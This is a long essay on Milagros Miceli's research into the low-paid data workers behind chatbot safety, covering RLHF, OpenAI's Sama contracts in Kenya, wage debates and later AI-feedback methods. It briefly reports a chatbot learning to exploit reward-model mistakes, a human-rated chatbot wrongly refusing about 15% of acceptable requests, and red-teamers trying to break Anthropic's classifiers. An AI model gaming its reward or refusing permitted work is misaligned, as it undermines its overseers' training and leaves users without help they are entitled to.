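# Milagros Miceli on the human data work behind chatbot safety

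## How human labels make a chatbot safer, and what OpenAI bought from Sama

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute. She studies data workers, the people who produce, label, rate or check data for AI systems. She argues that outsourced data workers are poorly paid for making chatbots safe for everyone else, that the work harms their mental health, and that the companies that profit should be held accountable.

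A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet. Some of that writing is abusive, sexual or violent, and a raw model will reproduce it. There is too much text to clean by hand. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, estimated that a team of hundreds would need decades to read through the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers instead collect a fairly small number of human judgements and train further models to apply them at scale. They do this in two different ways, and much of the confusion about the Kenyan case comes from mixing them up.

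### Rating answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people have rated as better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, before ChatGPT existed. Contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs in which one answer beat another, depending on the number of answers.

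From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how a rater would score it. Only the differences between the numbers matter. If two answers A and B to the same prompt receive the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to a polite answer and 1 to an insulting one. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the rater prefers the polite answer. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picked the polite answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the insulting one. Changing the scores to 3 and 0 would raise the predicted probability to 0.95 and cut the penalty for a polite choice to 0.05.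 Over many thousands of pairs, such adjustments bring the scores into line with the raters' preferences.

The last step doesn't involve raters. The chatbot answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score for straying too far from the model that had learned by imitation, because a chatbot can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The technique spread quickly, and the AI Now Institute lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that use it.

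In 2022, this training brought only limited gains in safety. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when labeling the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluation. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for something toxic, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. The researchers thought this obedience was perhaps the model's greatest limitation, and planned to train later versions to refuse some requests. A company about to release such a model to the public had good reason to want a separate check on its outputs.

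### Labelling harmful text

A toxicity classifier provides that check. It is a separate model, trained on labelled examples, that detects harmful text so a developer can filter it out. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. OpenAI started by dividing such text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for severity. It wrote labelling instructions, and data workers employed through outside vendors read passages one at a time and assigned each to a category. Regular sessions on borderline cases led to revised instructions, and OpenAI's own auditors checked samples of the labels.

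The researchers then trained a small GPT model to give eight scores for any passage, one for each of the five categories and each of the three most severe subcategories. A developer can run the classifier on what users type, what the chatbot writes, or the training data for the next model.

The human labels greatly improved the detection of harmful text. In one experiment, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for detecting self-harm content, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score only to 0.086. When the researchers added 60,000 labelled passages from OpenAI's user traffic, it rose to 0.621.

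In a random sample of ordinary traffic, only 3.4% of passages earned any harmful label, so workers would have spent nearly all their time confirming that harmless text was harmless. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier selected passages that it scored as probably harmful or uncertain. Workers labelled these along with some random ones, and the harmful share rose to about 40%. This is sensible engineering, but it meant that workers met harmful passages about twelve times as often. They also had to relabel a whole suspect batch if an audit found that more than 30% of its passages were mislabelled, which added to their load.

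Markov and colleagues briefly address the workers' welfare. They state that counsellors vetted all annotators and told them about the risks before they opted in, that the vendors gave them access to mental health resources, and that they could opt out at any point. The acknowledgements thank data workers for "handling sensitive content", but no vendor is named.

### The Sama contracts

Five months later, on 18 January 2023, Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had bought labels for harmful text from Sama, an outsourcing firm with headquarters in San Francisco and workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, which marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. The report draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees who spoke anonymously. The documents are strong evidence about money and dates, but the description of the work depends on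 the four employees' accounts. Later interviews with named workers agree with those accounts on most points.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Starting that November, it sent tens of thousands of text passages. Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one for each subject. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast with named workers, puts the number at about 50, and *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a Guardian report from the same year, puts it at 51. Quartz gave 200, apparently taking the figure from the number of jobs Sama cut when it left a separate contract with Facebook. The workers told The Wall Street Journal that they did not know at first that OpenAI was the client.

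OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Perrigo estimated that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, with the top rate going to senior workers who checked the others' labels. The most junior workers, who were the majority, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (then about $170), plus a bonus of around $70 for the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. A junior worker who beat every target still made only $1.44 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi.

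Sama disputed this and gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top. It added that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference between the two rates should not be read as Sama's profit. Even on Sama's figures, though, the client paid between three and nearly nine times what the workers received. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, said in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that he and his colleagues earned roughly $1 an hour and sometimes less. Of the three accounts, the range of $1.32 to $2 is the best supported, at least for the junior majority, because Perrigo saw payslips. An OpenAI spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not known how little of its fee the workers received.

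The accounts of the workload differ more. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 words to well over 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have a little over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Part of the disagreement may come from changes over time, since the workers told The Wall Street Journal that the passages were at first no more than two sentences long and later grew to five or six paragraphs. But they also remembered reading hundreds a day at times, which is hard to reconcile with Sama's figure.

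All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama disputed the claim about groups and said workers could see licensed therapists, individually or in groups, at any time. Sama also said it covered the cost of psychiatrists, according to an extract of the Guardian's reporting on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on sexual content, told The Wall Street Journal that sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour and that a counsellor would ask how his day had been. Both sides could be telling the truth, since Sama could have provided licensed therapists while workers had little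 time to see them or got little from the sessions.

OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. It told Perrigo it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. Markov and colleagues give much the same assurances about OpenAI's vendors in general. Neither statement describes any check by OpenAI on whether workers in Nairobi had these protections.

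Sama cancelled the labelling work in February 2022 and delivered the last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It attributes the cancellation to a separate pilot project, begun that February, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama says OpenAI then sent further instructions covering some categories that are illegal to hold. Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, then ended the pilot and gave notice on everything else. OpenAI called the matter a miscommunication and said it had never wanted material showing child sexual abuse and had not opened the files.

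Four employees told Perrigo that their managers had given another reason, an article TIME published on 14 February about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits either explanation, and both may be true. Because the work ended early, OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000, and it put the partnership's value at about $150,000. Most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work, though bad, had been a way to provide for their families.

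In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and text work and focus on labelling images for computer vision. When Meta ended a contract with Sama in April 2026, saying that the firm did not meet its standards, Sama again said that its employees received a living wage, full benefits and professional counselling, Africanews (2026) reported.

### Who did the rating

OpenAI used the labels from Nairobi to build a classifier. It confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and had helped remove toxic text from training data. The dates and categories suggest that this was probably the same classifier that Markov and colleagues describe, but OpenAI did not say so to Perrigo or in the paper.

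Much of the press nonetheless called the work RLHF. TheWrap introduced Mathenge's team as an example of it, and Big Technology Podcast advertised its episode *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing* as the human side of RLHF. OpenAI added to the confusion in July 2023, when it told ITWeb Africa for *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* that data annotation was one of many streams of its work "to collect human feedback". Any label is human feedback in a loose sense, but the workers in these accounts sorted single passages by type of harm. None of them describes comparing two answers from a chatbot, which is what training a reward model requires.

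Ouyang and colleagues describe a different group of raters, about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey, and 17 of them agreed that the pay was fair. The largest groups among the respondents were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American, and no one gave Kenyan as a nationality. These raters did see some sensitive material, and OpenAI had screened them for their ability to recognise it, but sexual and violent answers were too rare to show a significant difference between models. There is less evidence about the workers who helped train ChatGPT itself. In 2023, NBC News spoke to two contractors who had done so, one of them a man in Kansas City who earned $15 an hour.

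This evidence does not rule out that Kenyans also rated answers for OpenAI, which does not disclose the outsourcing firms it uses. But the harm reported from Nairobi is evidence about labelling for a classifier. AI feedback, in which a model rates answers by following written principles, could replace all 40 of those raters without changing the work of labelling for the classifier.

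## Miceli's argument that users are protected at workers' expense

Miceli was making her case before TIME reported on the Nairobi contracts. In October 2022, she, Adrienne Williams and Timnit Gebru argued in the Noema essay *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that AI runs on "millions of underpaid workers" and that ending their exploitation should be central to AI ethics. Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver, and Gebru, who founded the DAIR Institute, had co-led Google's ethical AI team. The essay's main example of traumatic work was content moderation for Facebook, where Sama's workers in Kenya had 50 seconds to judge each video. Little of the essay was about chatbots. Miceli applied the argument to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, once the Nairobi work was public.

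Put together, her essays and interviews from those years make an argument in five steps:

1. People can use chatbots and social media comfortably only because data workers have read or watched harmful material and labelled it.
2. This work damages many of the workers' mental health.
3. Companies pass the work to outsourcing firms and platforms, which recruit people with few other options, pay them little and bind them to secrecy.
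4. The companies that order the work profit from it, and outsourcing lets them deny responsibility for the workers.
5. Users' safety therefore comes at the workers' expense, and the companies owe the workers better pay and protection.

One could summarize Miceli's argument as a claim that harm is moved from users to workers, but those are not her words. She came closest in July 2024, when she told Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* that without content moderators nobody could use social media, search engines or ChatGPT "without getting seriously scarred, psychologically speaking".

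These essays and interviews also don't mention RLHF. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (2023), Williams and Miceli counted the thumbs up or down that users give ChatGPT as unpaid labour. An undated set of slides by Miceli lists a task in which workers indicate which suggestion "is better", the kind of comparison used to train reward models. But the argument about users' safety is based on moderation and labelling, which the workers in Nairobi also described.

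"Relocated" is a little misleading, because the amount of harm changes too. A few dozen people read tens of thousands of passages so that a classifier could screen text for millions of users. The total distress is probably far smaller than if every user had met the abuse directly, but it is concentrated in a few people. A defender of the industry could call that a good trade. Because the workers are so few, treating them well would cost very little per user, so the dispute is mostly about steps 3 and 4.

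Miceli has since made a stronger claim about motive. In a lecture in Buenos Aires, she called the hiding of data work "a deliberate institutional design strategy to avoid costs and responsibility", according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry* in December 2025. The quotation came through an Argentine newspaper, so the exact words are uncertain. In the trailer for the documentary *In the Belly of AI*, which Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* broadcast in August 2026, she asks what the companies are trying to hide.

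The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that workers are hidden. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who co-wrote the film, told Democracy Now! that companies use non-disclosure agreements to keep unreleased models from competitors, and because developers worry that workers who compare notes will bias the data. He thinks companies also want to conceal the workers and keep them divided. All of these reasons could be true at once. The five steps don't depend on which ones are, because a company could owe its workers more even if it never planned to escape responsibility.

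### Whose judgement the labels record

In their fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that the labels mostly reflected the client's opinions, a point the reporting from Nairobi largely left out. Engineers often treat data workers as a source of bias because they assume that each worker's opinions influence the labels.

They did their fieldwork in June and July 2019 at two firms that labelled images. One, in Buenos Aires, had about 200 data workers, many from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched projects under way, sometimes joined in, and drew on 24 interviews, including some with managers of labelling firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

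In one Sofia project, a client wanted faces sorted by sex, age and "ethnicity". Its emailed instructions offered seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. None obviously fits someone from Syria or Iraq, so the workers had no clear place in the scheme they were applying. They told the researchers that the task was easy. The firm's founder said of the client that, when in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

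The Buenos Aires firm worked in much the same way. A reviewer there recalled being certain of how she had interpreted some data until the client corrected her, and then deciding that she had been wrong all along. On another project, the client sent video of vehicles at a petrol station to count and classify but supplied no categories. The team found this freedom uncomfortable and tried to guess what the client would value. When asked what quality meant, managers at both firms said it was, roughly, doing what the client expects.

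The study can't show whether workers who find the labels obvious have absorbed the client's view or simply agree with it. Miceli and colleagues favour the first reading, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people come to see as natural. A direct test would give workers the same images under different instructions and compare the results. The study also covers only image labelling at firms that recruit from vulnerable groups, and many of the Sofia workers spoke too little English to answer in depth.

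Still, the basic finding applies fairly well to chatbots. OpenAI wrote the definitions that its labellers applied to harmful text, and told InstructGPT's raters how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. So the "human feedback" in such a system is partly the company's own view, applied by people it pays. This is often desirable for safety work, because a classifier trained on each labeller's own definition of hate speech would be of little use. It becomes a problem when a company presents the result as what people in general prefer. Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients record who chose the categories and who settled disagreements.

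Workers often know little about where these instructions come from. In Sofia, the man who managed the labelling of damaged cars did not know what the client wanted the pictures for. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a study of Latin American data workers, most of them in Venezuela, that combined 38 interviews with an analysis of labelling instructions. Most of the Venezuelan workers did not know who they were working for or what purpose the work served, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). Miceli, who has written with Posada, has seen instructions as long as 90 pages, usually in English. Platforms do not pay for the time workers spend reading or translating them.

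Miceli thinks companies would get better data if they let workers talk to each other and question the categories. In an April 2024 interview, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers*, she said her group was trying to measure whether higher pay, or instructions in workers' own languages, made models perform better. She wanted figures because few engineers trust qualitative research. If the effect were large, companies would have a selfish reason to treat data workers well, but she gave no results in the interview.

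### The Data Workers' Inquiry

By then Miceli had also changed how she worked. TIME's profile of her, quoted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says she had grown uncomfortable with being praised for her research while nothing changed for the people she studied. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which she launched with colleagues in July 2024, pays data workers to do the research themselves. It takes its name and approach from a questionnaire Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880.

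In 2025, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues described the design in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Over the first two years, 25 data workers from ten countries took part. Each had a contract for 50 to 70 hours at €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany. After training in research methods, they chose their own questions, interviewed co-workers and decided how to present the results. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. Local lawyers checked every work before publication because many of the workers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

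Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at Sama in Nairobi, interviewed other migrant women there about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. While doing so, she learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in the city without money to leave. She and the organisers raised money that paid for 11 women's passports and tickets home. An outside academic with a questionnaire would probably not have learned most of this or been able to help.

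The inquiries can show that an abuse happened and how, but not how common it is, because of how the project chose participants. It accepted only data workers who were already involved in organising, which the Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* describes as "a decisive sampling criterion", and its organisers recruited largely through people they already knew. They had good reasons for the criterion, since experienced activists are better placed to handle retaliation and the project is meant to support organising. But workers who join a union or campaign are more likely than others to have had a bad employer, or to be angry with their current one. The bias could also run the other way, because people in the worst jobs may be too frightened to organise.

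Not all participants shared the organisers' politics. One openly supported neoliberal economic policies, which led Miceli and colleagues to ask whether their method left room for such views. This disagreement is mildly reassuring about the independence of the results, though it comes from only one person. The project is still adding work, and in August 2026 it published Luciana's *This is Capitalism*, about outsourced data workers in Spain who provide services for Apple.

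Broader surveys give a better sense of typical conditions. Casilli told Democracy Now! that he and his colleagues had interviewed more than 4,000 data workers in over 30 countries across six years, and described them as "really poorly paid". That supports Miceli's point about low wages, but it doesn't show how many of those workers handle disturbing material or how many it harms.

### Is $2 an hour fair pay in Nairobi?

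Williams and Miceli call it a myth that $2 an hour is fair in countries such as Kenya and that paying more would disrupt local economies. The opposing case is better than the word "myth" suggests. Formal jobs are scarce in Kenya, and Sama has long presented its jobs as a way out of poverty. It also let economists test whether those jobs helped, which is unusual for an outsourcing firm.

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. The researchers randomly assigned 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to the course alone, and 281 to neither. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the programme's effects.

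After about two and a half years, people in the job-referral group earned 37% more than the comparison group, whose average was 13,440 Kenyan shillings a month. Unemployment was 10 percentage points lower, from a base of 30%. Earnings were 60% higher for women and 26% higher for men. The group also had larger savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so those who did probably gained about twice the average. The course alone had no clear benefit.

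This is strong evidence that a job at Sama was better than what most applicants would otherwise have found, but weaker evidence that the work was well paid. The job-referral group also worked 22% more hours than the comparison group, so its hourly earnings were only about 12% higher. Much of the benefit came from having steady work. Average pay, including benefits, was $301 a month, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, and Atkin and colleagues call it "generous". Spread over 22 nine-hour shifts, it comes to about $1.52 an hour, the minimum wage TIME reported for a receptionist in Nairobi. Both comparisons can be correct because Kenya sets different minimum wages for different occupations.

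The trial also provides little evidence about the work Miceli objects to most. It began in April 2017, and the participants hired by Sama did jobs such as tagging images and classifying data, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. The final surveys ended before OpenAI sent its first passages about sexual abuse. Reading about child abuse all day could be a bad job even if labelling street scenes improves workers' lives. In the trailer for *In the Belly of AI*, three Kenyan data workers dismiss one AI company's claim to lift people out of poverty, and one of them calls it "manipulation". They may be right about their own jobs, but the trial is much better evidence about average earnings than their comments are.

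Miceli's main reply is that comparing $2 with local wages is the wrong test. Williams and Miceli argue that pay should depend on "the nature of the work performed and the value it generates". Miceli told Dachwitz that people should ask why technology companies with billions in revenue don't pay more. The trial can't refute this, because it measures only whether workers gained, and workers can gain from a job that pays them less than a fair share.

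Her standard is hard to turn into a wage, though. Nobody knows how much of ChatGPT's revenue to credit to one labelled passage, and neither essay gives a way to calculate it. Basing pay on the nature of the work is more practical. Sama did pay a premium of about $70 a month for explicit material, so in practice the dispute is over whether that was anywhere near enough.

Another worry is that higher wages would drive the jobs away. This looks weak for the OpenAI contracts, because doubling the pay of three dozen junior workers on about $240 a month would have cost less than $9,000 a month, too little to disrupt Nairobi's economy or trouble OpenAI. The worry is more serious across the whole industry, and Williams and colleagues partly accept it. They argue that companies unable to exploit labour would spread harmful technologies more slowly because it would no longer make financial sense. Slower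 growth would probably mean less data work. Yet Miceli told Dachwitz that workers in the Inquiry want more stable contracts as well as higher wages, and in her own fieldwork in Sofia, people who were mostly content with their pay also wanted steadier work. If higher wages did slow the industry, some of the workers she wants to help would lose out.

Miceli's best-known comparison, made with Williams, contrasts US contractors who earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT with Kenyans who earned less than $2 for "similar tasks" for the same client. The figures are real, but the comparison is loose. The $15 matches the wage of a single contractor in Kansas City, who did not do the Nairobi workers' job of labeling text for a classifier. The Kenyan figure is also after tax, while the American one appears to be before tax.

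None of this closes the gap, because even if a dollar bought three times as much in Nairobi as in Kansas City, $2 in Nairobi would buy only what $6 buys in Kansas City. Williams and Miceli point out that the main difference between the tasks is that the Kenyans had to read the "toxic" material. That is a reason to pay them more. But the comparison can't show that OpenAI valued Kenyan labour at a seventh of the American rate, because OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Much of the difference arose because Sama paid its workers far less than that.

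Miceli gives a clearer example from platform work. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that workers in Germany and Venezuela receive different pay for the same task, though she gave no figures. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protection among data workers in the United States as well.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from all this?

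Williams and colleagues began their 2022 essay by dismissing the idea of superintelligent machines with their own agency as "far from reality" and a distraction from real harms. Their forecast about technology could be right even if their claim about public attention is wrong, and vice versa.

The forecast has held up poorly. As late as December 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported Miceli as saying that AI "does not create" and only mixes human work into something worse. Yet in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No existing system outperforms people at everything, so the machines in the essay remain hypothetical, but it is no longer safe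 to assume that they are "far from reality". Her argument about labour doesn't depend on that assumption, since a company can underpay its data workers whether or not it is close to building superintelligence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who had read such warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this result to support the broader point that concern about one danger from AI tends to go along with concern about others.

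The experiments measured what members of the public worry about shortly after reading something, not what legislators put on the agenda or what foundations fund. The present harms Hoes listed when announcing the results were bias, misinformation and job loss, not the treatment of data workers. So Miceli could still be right about politics, though her own experience suggests otherwise. Williams and Miceli noted that labour exploitation had received significant press attention in 2023, a year when warnings about extinction were also widespread. Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that if the hype had brought journalists to her, it was because they wanted a counterpart to it.

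In the same interview Miceli accused Elon Musk and Sam Altman of crying "fake crocodile tears" over existential risk while blocking every attempt at effective regulation. By late 2026 that no longer described the industry as a whole. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. The evidence on Altman is mixed, however, because his own proposal that month was for limits on AI that the laboratories would agree among themselves. Amodei's proposed rules deal with dangerous models and would not change what outsourcing firms pay data labelers.

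## Whether chatbot safety still depends on low-paid workers

In April 2024 Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that data workers' tasks may change but the need for the workers is growing, and that people who expect them to become unnecessary are mistaken. AI developers have meanwhile spent years teaching models to do the labelling. In a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

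The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. A laboratory can stop buying human ratings of harm and still hire thousands of people to rate helpfulness. It can also replace low-paid raters with highly paid ones, or keep the low-paid raters and stop showing them disturbing text. Miceli's argument is about people who are badly paid to read things that hurt them, so showing that humans still work somewhere in the process is not enough to support it.

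### How a model can rate answers

Anthropic published the best-known method of AI feedback in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without any human ratings of harm. They started with a chatbot that RLHF had made helpful but not safe, and wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles about harm.

In the first stage, the researchers gave this chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They told it to criticise each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. For example, if it had explained how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it would point out that this invades the neighbour's privacy and rewrite the answer as a refusal. After four rounds for each prompt, the researchers trained a fresh language model to imitate the rewritten answers.

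The second stage replaced the human rater. The newly trained model wrote two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. Another model received both as a multiple-choice question, with a principle for deciding which was less harmful. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1. If q is the resulting probability for A, the reward model's training penalty is

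$$L = -q \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-q)\ln\bigl(1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr)$$

With a human rater, q is always 1 or 0. The earlier reward model predicted a probability of 0.73 that the polite answer would beat the insulting one, and its penalty was 0.31 when a person chose the polite answer. If an AI rater is 80% sure that the polite answer is better, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 1.31, or about 0.51. This penalty is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.8, so the reward model learns how close each decision was. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than rounding every AI rating to 1 or 0. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

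This produced 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, which replaced all the human ones. But the researchers combined the AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the reward model's training data. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to make earlier chatbots misbehave, and a model had generated the rest by imitating such prompts. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished chatbots.

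In those tests, crowdworkers judged the new chatbot to be more harmless than one trained on human ratings of harm. But the comparison was slightly biased toward the new chatbot, because the earlier raters had often rewarded evasive answers, while Anthropic told the new testers to prefer answers that explained their refusal. Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

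Bai and colleagues hoped the method would end the need for an "army of human red teamers", who attack a chatbot to find its weaknesses. They called that work "rather unsavory". They presented ending the need for it as a side benefit, while their main aims were to supervise more capable models and make the rules behind a chatbot's behaviour easier to inspect.

### Written rules and artificial examples

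A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the model's discretion. OpenAI wanted tighter control, and had seen human raters fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions of their own. Some had favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer refuses the request or criticises the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

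$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness, φ_i is usually the probability that statement i is true, and w_i is its weight. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the ordinary reward model scores a dangerous answer 2 and any refusal 1. If refusing has a weight of 4 and scolding the user has a weight of −2, a polite refusal scores 5, a preachy refusal 3 and the dangerous answer 2. The researchers adjusted the weights so that, wherever possible, better answers scored at least 1 point higher than worse ones, using about 27,000 answers that a model had written to specification.

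The researchers labelled only 518 answers themselves, to tune the grading model. For comparison, they also trained a chatbot the older way, using human ratings. Experienced annotators wrote or sampled four answers to each of several thousand prompts and scored them from 1 to 7. In a blind test, the chatbot trained on these ratings gave no unsafe answers but wrongly refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The rule-based chatbot gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time and wrongly refused about 3% of acceptable requests. Mu and colleagues reasonably consider this a better balance, though a developer who cared only about preventing harmful answers would have kept the human ratings.

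The method still used two kinds of human label. People ranked answers for helpfulness, and a moderation classifier found the unsafe prompts. OpenAI trained that classifier in much the same way as the one Markov and colleagues had described. An automated method in 2024 therefore still relied partly on labels of the kind the Nairobi workers produced.

OpenAI cut the human role further that December with *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, a method for models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI gives a model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. A second model with access to the policy scores the results. OpenAI then trains on the best examples with the policy deleted from the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules rather than read them in the prompt. It then applies reinforcement learning, with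 a model again judging the answers. People no longer need to write or rate the safety answers, but they still write the policies, and the starting model has already been trained separately to be helpful.

All of these methods change how the chatbot itself behaves. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is closer to the job in Nairobi because it describes training a separate filter on artificial examples. People write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A model then generates requests and answers of both kinds, including translations and disguised versions, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. Nobody has to read and label thousands of real passages first. But 183 people still tested an early version, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it for prizes of up to $15,000.

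Artificial examples have become much more useful since 2022, when they barely helped OpenAI's classifier detect self-harm text. The comparison with Anthropic's filters is loose, because those mainly target help with chemical and similar weapons. Even if a model can write a convincing request for a nerve agent recipe, an AI company may still need human labels for sexual abuse or hate speech in Swahili.

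In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the short list of principles for its chatbot, Claude, with a constitution that explains at length how Claude should behave and why. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. AI feedback therefore now covers the chatbot's whole character, not only harm. The announcement does not give the number of human ratings Anthropic still buys.

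The argument for replacing human workers is strong for comparisons of harmlessness, and Anthropic had shown it was possible more than a year before Miceli's interview. The argument is weaker for the classifier labels at the centre of the Kenyan case, and all of these methods still need some people.

### The people who still rate chatbots

The largest visible group works through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, puts the number of Outlier freelancers at 900,000 worldwide. That figure probably includes many who seldom get work, since the platform releases tasks in batches and workers compete to claim them. AFP (2025) lists OpenAI and Microsoft among Scale AI's clients.

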